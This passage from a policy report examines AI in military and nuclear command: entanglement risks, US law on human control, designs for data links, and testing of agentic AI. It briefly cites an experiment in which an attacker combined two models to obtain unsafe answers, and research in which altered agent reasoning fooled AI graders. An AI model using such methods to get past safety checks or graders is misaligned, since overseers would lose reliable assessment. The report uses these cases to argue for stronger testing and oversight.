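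There are good reasons for nuclear and conventional forces to share systems. A missile launch matters to an air-defense crew in the Pacific as well as to the president, and paying for two sets of satellites to detect it would be wasteful. Daily use by conventional forces also reveals faults that might go unnoticed for years in a system reserved for nuclear war.

### Entanglement

James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made the main argument against sharing in *Escalation through Entanglement*, a 2018 article in *International Security*. Entanglement here means that nuclear and conventional forces depend on the same equipment, so an attack meant for one also affects the other.

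Suppose China and the United States are fighting a conventional war over Taiwan. American infrared satellites are helping missile defenses shoot down Chinese conventional missiles, so China disables a satellite to get its missiles through to an airfield. The United States has now also lost part of its ability to see a nuclear attack coming, and it can't be sure why China disabled the satellite.

Acton described three ways this could lead to nuclear war. American leaders might interpret the satellite attack as the first step of a nuclear strike. They might not believe a strike was coming but act anyway, fearing that another such attack would leave them unable to limit the damage if one came. Or they might fear losing their own nuclear forces and feel pressure to use them first. Cyber operations add another problem, because a spy who breaks into a shared network to read conventional plans can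 look much like a saboteur preparing to disable it.

China's doctrine of attacking command systems first makes the scenario plausible. The Pentagon's 2018 nuclear review listed attacks on nuclear command and warning systems among the non-nuclear attacks that might lead the United States to consider a nuclear response.

A defender of sharing could argue that this threat is useful because China may leave a satellite alone if it knows that an attack could start a nuclear war. That would also benefit the conventional forces that use the satellite. The threat could work against an opponent who knows what the satellite does and believes the threat. Relying on it in a war is dangerous, however, because an opponent who is losing may take the risk anyway, or may not realize that a particular ground station has a nuclear role.

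More satellites in lower orbits could reduce the danger, since losing one would matter less and cause less alarm. The danger would remain if an enemy tried to disable many at once. Acton recommended starting with changes that a country can make alone, such as ensuring that war planners consider these risks before they choose targets.

### Law and policy on nuclear AI

The U.S. Congress set out its position on AI in nuclear command in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the defense policy act that became law in December 2024. The first of the section's two parts is a "sense of Congress", an opinion without legal force. It describes AI as an opportunity to make strategic communications and early warning networks more secure, plan more efficiently to reduce the risk of collateral damage, and model how weapons work as they age. It also urges particular care that AI does not make critical strategic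 assets easier to compromise.

The second part is a statement of US policy that AI efforts "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Congress listed three ways they could do so: by affecting how weapons systems function, how communications from command authorities are validated, or "the principle of requiring positive human actions" when carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

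Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, describes it in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as ensuring that final authorization stays under human control, but the wording is weaker. The phrase "should not" is not a prohibition, and the section contains no test for what counts as compromising a safeguard, no reporting requirement and no penalty. Its clause about human action covers only carrying out the president's decision, not the warning that might lead to that decision.

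Executive policy is broader. The Pentagon's 2022 nuclear review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. "Informing" should cover warning. Gen. Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, repeated the promise in March 2025 and added that AI would remain subordinate to human authority. But a later administration can change the policy without asking Congress.

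Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was useful, coming from two rivals that agree on little else in this area, but it included no way to check compliance and didn't cover the software that advises the people who decide. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command. The United States and Russia were among the few countries that opposed it.

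Later US legislation seems to have added little. The Institute for Law & AI picked out five AI provisions in the defense act for fiscal year 2026 as especially notable, including ones on a committee on future AI and security requirements for AI purchases, but none is specifically about nuclear command. A subcommittee proposal from May 2026, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, has no bill section on AI in NC3 either, but it would have the Pentagon report on its plans for nuclear forces and their command system every four years instead of every two.

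Adm. Richard Correll, who now heads Strategic Command, said in 2026 that the Pentagon was modernizing nuclear command while also integrating AI and autonomous systems, as Salem reports in *STRATCOM*. In GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, he emphasizes protecting the integrity of the information used to make operational decisions. That is probably the right priority, but Cotton's testimony still appears to be the command's most detailed public commitment on human control.

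### Where AI could help

Maintenance is the least controversial use of AI in nuclear command. In 2010, software that learned the normal timing of the launch centers' queries might have detected the first out-of-turn queries and identified the equipment likely at fault. It would not need any connection to launch controls, and a false alarm would only take up some of a technician's time. But a better fault detector only helps if someone acts on what it finds, and the Air Force already had a cheap way to prevent the 2010 failure but hadn't used it.

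The case for AI in cyber defense is stronger now than when most of the equipment was analog. People can't watch every connection among 250 systems, but software can check all of them at once for unusual activity. Letting the software respond by itself is dangerous, though. If it wrongly flagged a communications link as under attack and shut the link down, it could block a genuine presidential order. In nuclear command, it would be safer for the software to alert a person, or to isolate only equipment with a working backup.

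Using AI in early warning offers the largest benefit and the largest risk. In the 18 months to June 1980, American command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings, almost seven a day, plus 147 about possible threats to North America. AI that sorted harmless heat sources from missiles more accurately could reduce this burden and give leaders more time. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and a submarine-launched one can take much less, so even two extra minutes would be valuable.

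However, even a low error rate may be too high. At the 1979–80 rate of about 98 possible threats a year, a model that mistook 1% of them for attacks would raise about one false alarm a year. If a second, fully independent assessment had the same error rate, both would be wrong about the same threat only about once a century. Using the same model for both assessments would remove much of that protection.

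Training the AI is also difficult. Developers have plenty of data on ordinary launches, tests and false alarms, but none on a large nuclear attack, because there has never been one. They would have to simulate one, and a real attacker might not behave like the simulation.

Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND held workshops on these questions and reported the results in 2018. Some experts at the workshops thought AI could make nuclear war less likely by giving leaders more accurate information. Others feared that militaries would adopt it before it was ready, or that an enemy would learn to deceive it. Both views are reasonable, and which one proves right will depend largely on whether AI adds a source of evidence or replaces one.

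### Is human approval enough?

Suppose AI software combines the satellite and radar data and calculates a 94% chance that 40 missiles are on their way. An officer accepts the estimate, a general confirms it, and the president decides. A human is in the loop at every stage, as policy requires, but all three rely on the same AI estimate.

The officers of 1980 rejected the false warning because the direct feeds contradicted it, the numbers made no sense, and different screens showed different things. Software designed to give everyone a single consistent picture could remove all three clues. The president would have only minutes to question the result and nothing to compare it with. Human approval is therefore necessary, but it is a strong safeguard only if the people giving it can see evidence not already interpreted by the AI.

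Going back to raw data isn't realistic. Even in 1980, the satellite system identified launches by comparing heat signatures with those of earlier Soviet missiles, and more satellites will produce far more data than people can read. NORAD's critics and defenders both valued a second path from the sensors to the command posts. A modern version could send satellite and radar data through separately built software to separate displays, and have an officer judge each before seeing the combined estimate. This would be slower and need more trained staff, and the two programs could still make the same mistakes.

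Allowing AI to cast doubt on a warning but never raise one would protect against false alarms, but officers could dismiss a real attack because of the model's output. That would break the "always" half of the rule, and an enemy planning a first strike would have a strong reason to try to manipulate the model into causing that mistake.

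## How can a military choose what to connect, and test the choice?

A military can decide about each link separately. It can connect systems more freely where staff have time to catch errors and can undo them. Several designs fall between a full merger and isolation, including the direct sensor feeds that let officers reject NORAD's false alarm in 1980. To test a design, a military has to deliberately cut links and plant errors, then see how its staff cope. The Pentagon's independent testing office could oversee such tests, but it is much smaller than it was in early 2025.

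### Designs between merging and isolating

In a federated data store, each office keeps its own database, and a shared search tool sends a user's query to all of them. Each office keeps control of the records it knows best, and there is no single copy for an intruder to corrupt. Conflicts between records also stay visible. But searches are slower and sometimes incomplete. If five databases are each available 98% of the time, and fail independently, all five will be available only about 90% of the time. The tool should list any database that didn't respond, or users may assume that its records agree with the results they see.

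A read-only link lets one office see another's records without changing them. A one-way link is stricter, because its hardware can't send anything back. Both protect the source from an intruder or a faulty program on the reader's side, but they don't protect the reader from false records, and they make corrections harder. For example, a supply officer who notices that a target's address belongs to a school can't fix the entry. A narrow return channel would help if it let the officer attach an objection to the record but not rewrite it.

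AI agents need limits on what they can change as well as what they can read. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, recommend removing any ability an AI system doesn't need for its task and keeping its permissions to the minimum. For example, a planning agent could read fuel stock figures and write a draft plan, but not edit those figures or the no-strike list. Software outside the agent would check each attempted action and block the forbidden ones.

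These limits take up staff time because people have to make the changes that the agent can't. They are also hard to maintain when many offices build their own agents. A Pentagon intelligence security official who doesn't work on Agent Network thought that governing all the department's agents would be nearly impossible, according to Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*. That is a good reason to set the limits in the shared platform rather than leave them to whoever builds each agent.

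An automatic halt stops a process when something looks wrong, such as two sources disagreeing about a building or an agent rewriting hundreds of records in a minute. It gives people time to check, but it will also stop good work. At the Iran campaign's average of 340 targets a day, a rule that wrongly stopped 2% of them would create about seven extra reviews a day. A rule that wrongly stopped 10% would create 34, and at 20 minutes each, staff would spend more than 11 hours a day on false alarms. Staff would probably start dismissing the alarms without checking them. An enemy who learned the rule could also trigger halts deliberately, so a halt should normally stop work on one target, not the whole campaign.

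A local node is a computer at a unit that holds its own copy of the map, the target records and the users' permissions. It lets the unit keep working without a connection, but the enemy might capture the node, and its copy can become outdated. For example, headquarters might add a hospital to the no-strike list while the unit is out of contact. The node could therefore block strikes on fixed buildings once its copy reaches a certain age, but still allow strikes on launchers that the unit can see for itself. When the connection returns, the node's records may conflict with those at headquarters. The safest rule is probably to keep the more restrictive entry until someone has checked it.

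A check that uses separate data, like the one that might have saved the school in Minab, needs its own staff and adds delay. It can also lose its independence over time. If reviewers find commercial maps useful for catching mistakes, someone will sensibly propose adding them to the targeting platform. Once they are added, target developers will have used the maps before the reviewers see the file, so the reviewers will need another source.

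### Four systems or one platform

A headquarters might have four separate systems, for maps, intelligence, supply and strike planning, that fail independently and are each down 2% of the time. All four would then be down together 0.000016% of the time (0.02⁴), or about five seconds a year. A single shared platform that was down 0.5% of the time would make each function available more often, but losing all four at once would be about 31,000 times more likely.

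| Arrangement (invented rates) | A given function is down | At least one function is down | All four are down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate systems | 2% (175 hours a year) | 7.8% | 0.000016% (5 seconds a year) |
| One shared platform | 0.5% (44 hours a year) | 0.5% | 0.5% (44 hours a year) |
| Shared platform with one common fallback | 0.05% (4.4 hours a year) | 0.05% | 0.05% (4.4 hours a year) |
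| Shared platform with a separate fallback for each function | 0.05% (4.4 hours a year) | 0.17% | 0.00005% (16 seconds a year) |

The separate systems look much worse if a job, such as a strike, needs all four functions. The strike would have to wait 7.8% of the time with separate systems, but only 0.5% with the platform. The platform is clearly better on an ordinary day, but a headquarters under attack may care more about never losing all four functions at once.

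Each fallback in the table works in only 90% of the platform's outages. A single shared fallback cuts the chance of total loss to a tenth. Four simple fallbacks that fail independently, such as an hour-old map on a laptop and a printed list of supplies, make total loss only about three times as likely as with four separate systems. The staff would work more slowly with fallbacks, and the table doesn't count that slowdown.

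The figure of 31,000 depends almost entirely on assuming that the separate systems fail independently. If all four use a power supply that is down 0.1% of the time, total loss is only about five times more likely with the platform than with separate systems. Separate systems in a real headquarters probably share a building, a power supply and some software, so the advantage of keeping them apart is likely to be much smaller than in the simple calculation. The fallbacks probably share some of these dependencies too, so their advantage is also likely to be smaller.

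### Five functions compared

The right design also depends on what the system does. The table's entries are judgments, not measurements, and a commander with better information might reasonably change several.

| Function | Gain from connection | Time to catch an error | Reversibility | Suitable link | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics forecasting | High: planners see shortages while drafting | Days or weeks | Usually reversible, at a cost | Two-way sharing, with agents allowed to draft orders | The last forecast and phone calls |
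| Sensor fusion | High: one sensor fills another's gaps | Seconds or minutes | The map is reversible, but a shot based on it is not | Shared picture that keeps each sensor's original report | Local sensors and radio |
| Target development | High: conflicts between records become visible | Minutes for launchers, days or more for buildings | Reversible until the strike | Wide reading, narrow writing and a check with separate data | Dated local copy, with no new fixed targets |
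| Strike approval | Moderate: less retyping and waiting | Minutes | Mostly irreversible after the weapon's release | Read-only file, a separate approver and a halt | Voice radio and authority delegated in advance |
| Nuclear warning | Moderate: more sensors can confirm or contradict a warning | Minutes | Irreversible after a launch | One-way feeds to separate displays | Direct sensor data at another command post |

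Logistics is the easiest place to connect more systems, because a planner who sees a bad forecast can often redirect the trucks the next day. But a day's delay can be too long in some cases, such as when a field hospital runs out of blood.

Target development is the hardest case because links can expose a mistake, but can also allow it to cause a strike that nobody can undo. Under the arrangement in the table, many analysts can therefore see a record and object to it, but few can clear it for attack.

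A system's label can also be misleading. A fuel forecast is low-risk while only supply officers use it. If software starts using the same forecast to rank aircraft for strikes, an error in it can affect which weapon a commander chooses, and the supply staff may not know about it. Whoever approves a new link should therefore identify the most dangerous way the data will be used and set protections for that use.

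### Why tests of the parts are not enough

The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing" when it announced Agent Network. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, asked whether existing methods could support such a promise. They took 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They examined each practice for assumptions about the system under test and found eight in total, which they sorted into four groups. AI agents weaken the assumptions in all four groups.

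One of their scenarios is an agent that helps plan a campaign. Commanders give it an objective, and it stores its earlier plans and updates its options as the enemy moves. It has three other agents separately model supply, strikes and intelligence collection, then combines their results into a plan.

Specifiability is the assumption that testers can describe in advance what the system might see and do, and can therefore test a representative sample of cases. But the planning agent chooses its own sources and devises its own steps, so in the field it may consult a database that no tester gave it.

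Stability means the system stays the same between tests and afterwards. Two staffs could give the planner identical information and receive different plans, because a small variation at an early step changes all the later ones. The agent's memory also changes how it behaves. Militaries usually repeat a test after a software update, but these changes happen without one, so nothing prompts a new test.

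Composability means that the behavior of tested parts is a good guide to the behavior of the whole. Suppose the strike agent plans to have a bridge destroyed on Wednesday, and the supply agent plans to send trucks over it on Thursday. Each plan could pass its own test because the two conflict only when combined. Richard and colleagues note that staff officers used to coordinate such plans themselves and could catch conflicts as they talked. If the planning agent takes over the coordination, that check disappears.

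A system is supervisable if a person understands it well enough, and has enough time and authority, to stop it. Supervision gets harder when several agents hand work to one another faster than anyone can follow.

A 2024 experiment that the study cites shows that two AI models can be less safe together than either is alone. An attacker using the models separately got unsafe answers from each less than 3% of the time, but succeeded 43% of the time by using them together. Testing each model alone would clearly have given the wrong impression of the risk. The attacker chose the combination to cause harm, so the 43% figure is little help in estimating how often an ordinary planning system would fail.

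A military can test the whole system, but the number of cases grows quickly with the number of components. Ten components with three possible settings each have 59,049 combinations. Engineers can cover every pair of settings in about 15 runs, which works well if most failures come from one or two settings. Nobody has established that this is true of groups of agents. Results also vary between runs, so a single successful demonstration is very weak evidence. In one comparison that the study cites, seven of ten recent methods for coordinating agents had effects smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

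The study has limits. Richard and colleagues inferred the weaknesses from descriptions of agents and tests, and did not test a military system. Because they used public documents, they may have missed classified programs that have already solved some of these problems. They also left for later research how to restore human supervision.

Human staffs don't meet the four assumptions very well either. Officers remember past plans, change their minds and give different answers to the same question. Militaries deal with this by exercising whole units and periodically recertifying them. Agents probably need similar checks throughout their service, as well as a test before purchase.

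### What an assurance case adds

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a particular use. It has a claim, evidence for the claim, and an argument for why the evidence applies to the system in the field. Richard and colleagues think this last part is the weakest in the case for agents. A planning agent might pass a thousand tests with clean data, but those results are weak evidence of how it will perform when an enemy is jamming the sensors.

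They conclude that the public record can't support a broad claim such as "the planner is safe", though narrower claims may be possible as methods mature. A narrow claim might be that the planner can't change the no-strike list. Testers would have the planner attempt a thousand changes and confirm that separate software blocked them all. The case for the claim would also depend on that software controlling the only route to the list, and on the field version matching the tested one. The case should name someone responsible for the remaining doubt and set an expiry date, with earlier expiry if a model, tool or data source is new.

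Such a narrow claim leaves a lot out. The planner could respect the no-strike list and still send trucks over a missing bridge. Broader goals are harder to turn into rules, because software can check whether an agent touched a file but not whether it understood the commander's intent. Assurance cases could also become paperwork that officials complete without thinking about the argument.

To check whether an agent has changed in service, staff could keep a frozen copy of the approved version and run a sample of live requests through both. If the answers differed by more than the usual variation, the working agent's memory might have changed its behavior. This check takes extra computing, and it can't show which version is right.

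Having another AI model grade the agent's work would be cheaper but risky. Richard and colleagues cite research in which changing an agent's written reasoning, without changing its actions, raised AI graders' false positives by as much as 90%. AI graders are probably useful for finding cases that people should examine, but much less suitable for certifying a system.

### Planted errors and disconnection drills

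Fault injection means putting a known error into a system to see how far it spreads and who notices. At a headquarters, testers could move a target's coordinates by 300 meters, give a year-old image today's date, or copy one report so that it looks like three. In a chain of agents, they could plant an error at each handoff to see which agent passes it on. Richard and colleagues suggest that testers work through an existing list of 14 ways that groups of agents fail.

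A perfect score on a short test is weaker evidence than it seems. If staff catch all 30 planted errors, their true miss rate for such errors could still be almost 10%, at the 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 1%, they would have to catch about 300 in a row. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, but testers tend to plant the kinds they have already thought of.

Planted errors are especially useful for testing human approval. An officer who accepts 99% of what the software recommends may have excellent software or may have stopped checking the recommendations. Evaluators can't tell which from the approval rate, but they can plant a few bad recommendations in an exercise and see whether the officer rejects them. These tests should run on a separate copy of the platform, because test data that reaches live screens can cause a false alarm, as it did at NORAD in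 1979.

In a disconnection drill, a commander cuts a unit off from the shared platform and has it continue its mission. The drill should time each stage of the disruption separately. In a hypothetical example, a brigade takes six minutes to notice that its map has stopped updating and another 25 to switch to its local copy. The link returns after three hours, and staff then need four more to reconcile 60 records that were changed both locally and on the platform. The network's log would show a three-hour outage, but the brigade had no reliable map for 31 minutes and had doubtful records for about seven hours.

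Whether that is acceptable depends on the function. A supply office can wait 31 minutes, but a cell hunting missile launchers might lose its target in that time. The length of each outage matters as well as the yearly total. The shared platform's 44 hours could be 88 half-hour interruptions, which a unit with a decent fallback would hardly notice, or one failure of almost two days.

Drills should also record how well the unit worked on its fallback, including how many decisions it got wrong. They take up training time and may reveal weaknesses to a watching enemy. A commander could start with an hour on a quiet day and extend the drill as the unit improves. But if commanders always announce the time in advance, staff will print the map beforehand, and the drill will overstate how well the unit copes.

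### The Pentagon's independent testers

The people who build a system have an interest in it passing its tests, so in 1983 Congress created an independent office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), to oversee tests of whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office's staff.

According to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), the order cut the office from 126 authorized civilian positions to 30. A staffing table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows 45 positions by January 2026. Its total for May 2025 is only 89, perhaps because it omits units the office later closed. On either count, the office has lost about half its positions or more. It also oversees fewer programs, down from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025,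 partly because some had finished testing or ended. There are now almost four programs per civilian position, up from two or three before the cuts.

Some of the losses are directly relevant to shared AI platforms. Military Times reports that the office closed one directorate that covered networked, space and missile defense systems and another that covered emerging technologies. It also set up new units for cyber and space and staffed them faster than most others. Staff told GAO that they had more programs than before, or programs outside their expertise. They lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped, and their secure space for classified work has shrunk.

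Rapid purchases are a particular gap in test oversight. In February 2026, DOT&E was overseeing 15 of about 110 programs on the "middle tier" path, which skips some of the usual steps. Its staff worried that the services could use this path to avoid required tests. GAO found a higher risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults, but it identified no case of this. GAO also found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes.

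Hegseth has defended faster buying by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." This argument can be right when troops need a tool urgently and a fault would harm only the unit that tries it. It is less convincing for a platform with more than 100,000 users, because a fault that testers miss can become an operational risk for all of them at once.

The office's results suggest that independent tests are worth having. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) rated testing as adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, about the same share as in the previous nine years. The cuts began when the fiscal year was two-thirds over, so this is not strong evidence that they did no harm. In 10 of 28 reports, the office did not have enough data for a full assessment. Of the 11 systems whose effectiveness it could judge, it found only four (36%) fully effective, compared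 with 53% over the previous nine years. Eleven systems are too few to show a trend, but even in those earlier years, almost half of the systems fell short in some way.

DOT&E's annual report has no chapter on MSS among its Pentagon-wide programs or on NGC2 among the Army's. DOT&E did, however, send Congress two reports on the Joint Fires Network, which is related to MSS, and one on testing whether AI systems can survive attack. In the annual report's chapter *Test and Evaluation Resources*, the office asked for realistic command networks on which to test the whole path from sensor to weapon, and said that measuring the risks of AI systems would require more expertise in software and data analysis. Fault injection and disconnection drills would need similar networks and expertise. In some of the past year's tests, certain networks were off limits to simulated cyberattacks.

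The office responsible for promoting responsible use of AI is also understaffed. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that GAO found the office had filled three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan were unfinished. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said staff had spent their time on other priorities, including guidance on generative AI.

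Outsiders can now see less of the testing. By July 31, 2026, DOT&E had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website, according to a letter to Hegseth from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, who asked for the reports to be restored (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). The Pentagon defended the staff cuts as a way to save money, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026), but that would not explain removing finished reports. DOT&E's current list of programs, the *T&E Oversight List* (2026), opens only with a Defense Department access card, so the public can't check whether MSS or Agent Network is on it. Vincent reports that experts have also urged the Pentagon's renamed AI office to publish as much as its predecessor did.

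The services have their own testing organizations, so DOT&E doesn't have to run every test itself. In a separate review of test policy, GAO made 13 recommendations, including bringing testers into a program's plans and testing in repeated rounds. The Pentagon fully accepted seven and partly accepted five. Warren and Norcross wrote in August that the Pentagon had not yet addressed any of the recommendations.

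An office with 45 civilian positions can't drill every headquarters that uses MSS, but it could require each command to run its own disconnection drills and report the recovery times. It could then send a small team to repeat the drill at a few commands without notice. Commands would have some incentive to report flattering times, but less if they knew an outsider might repeat the drill the following week.
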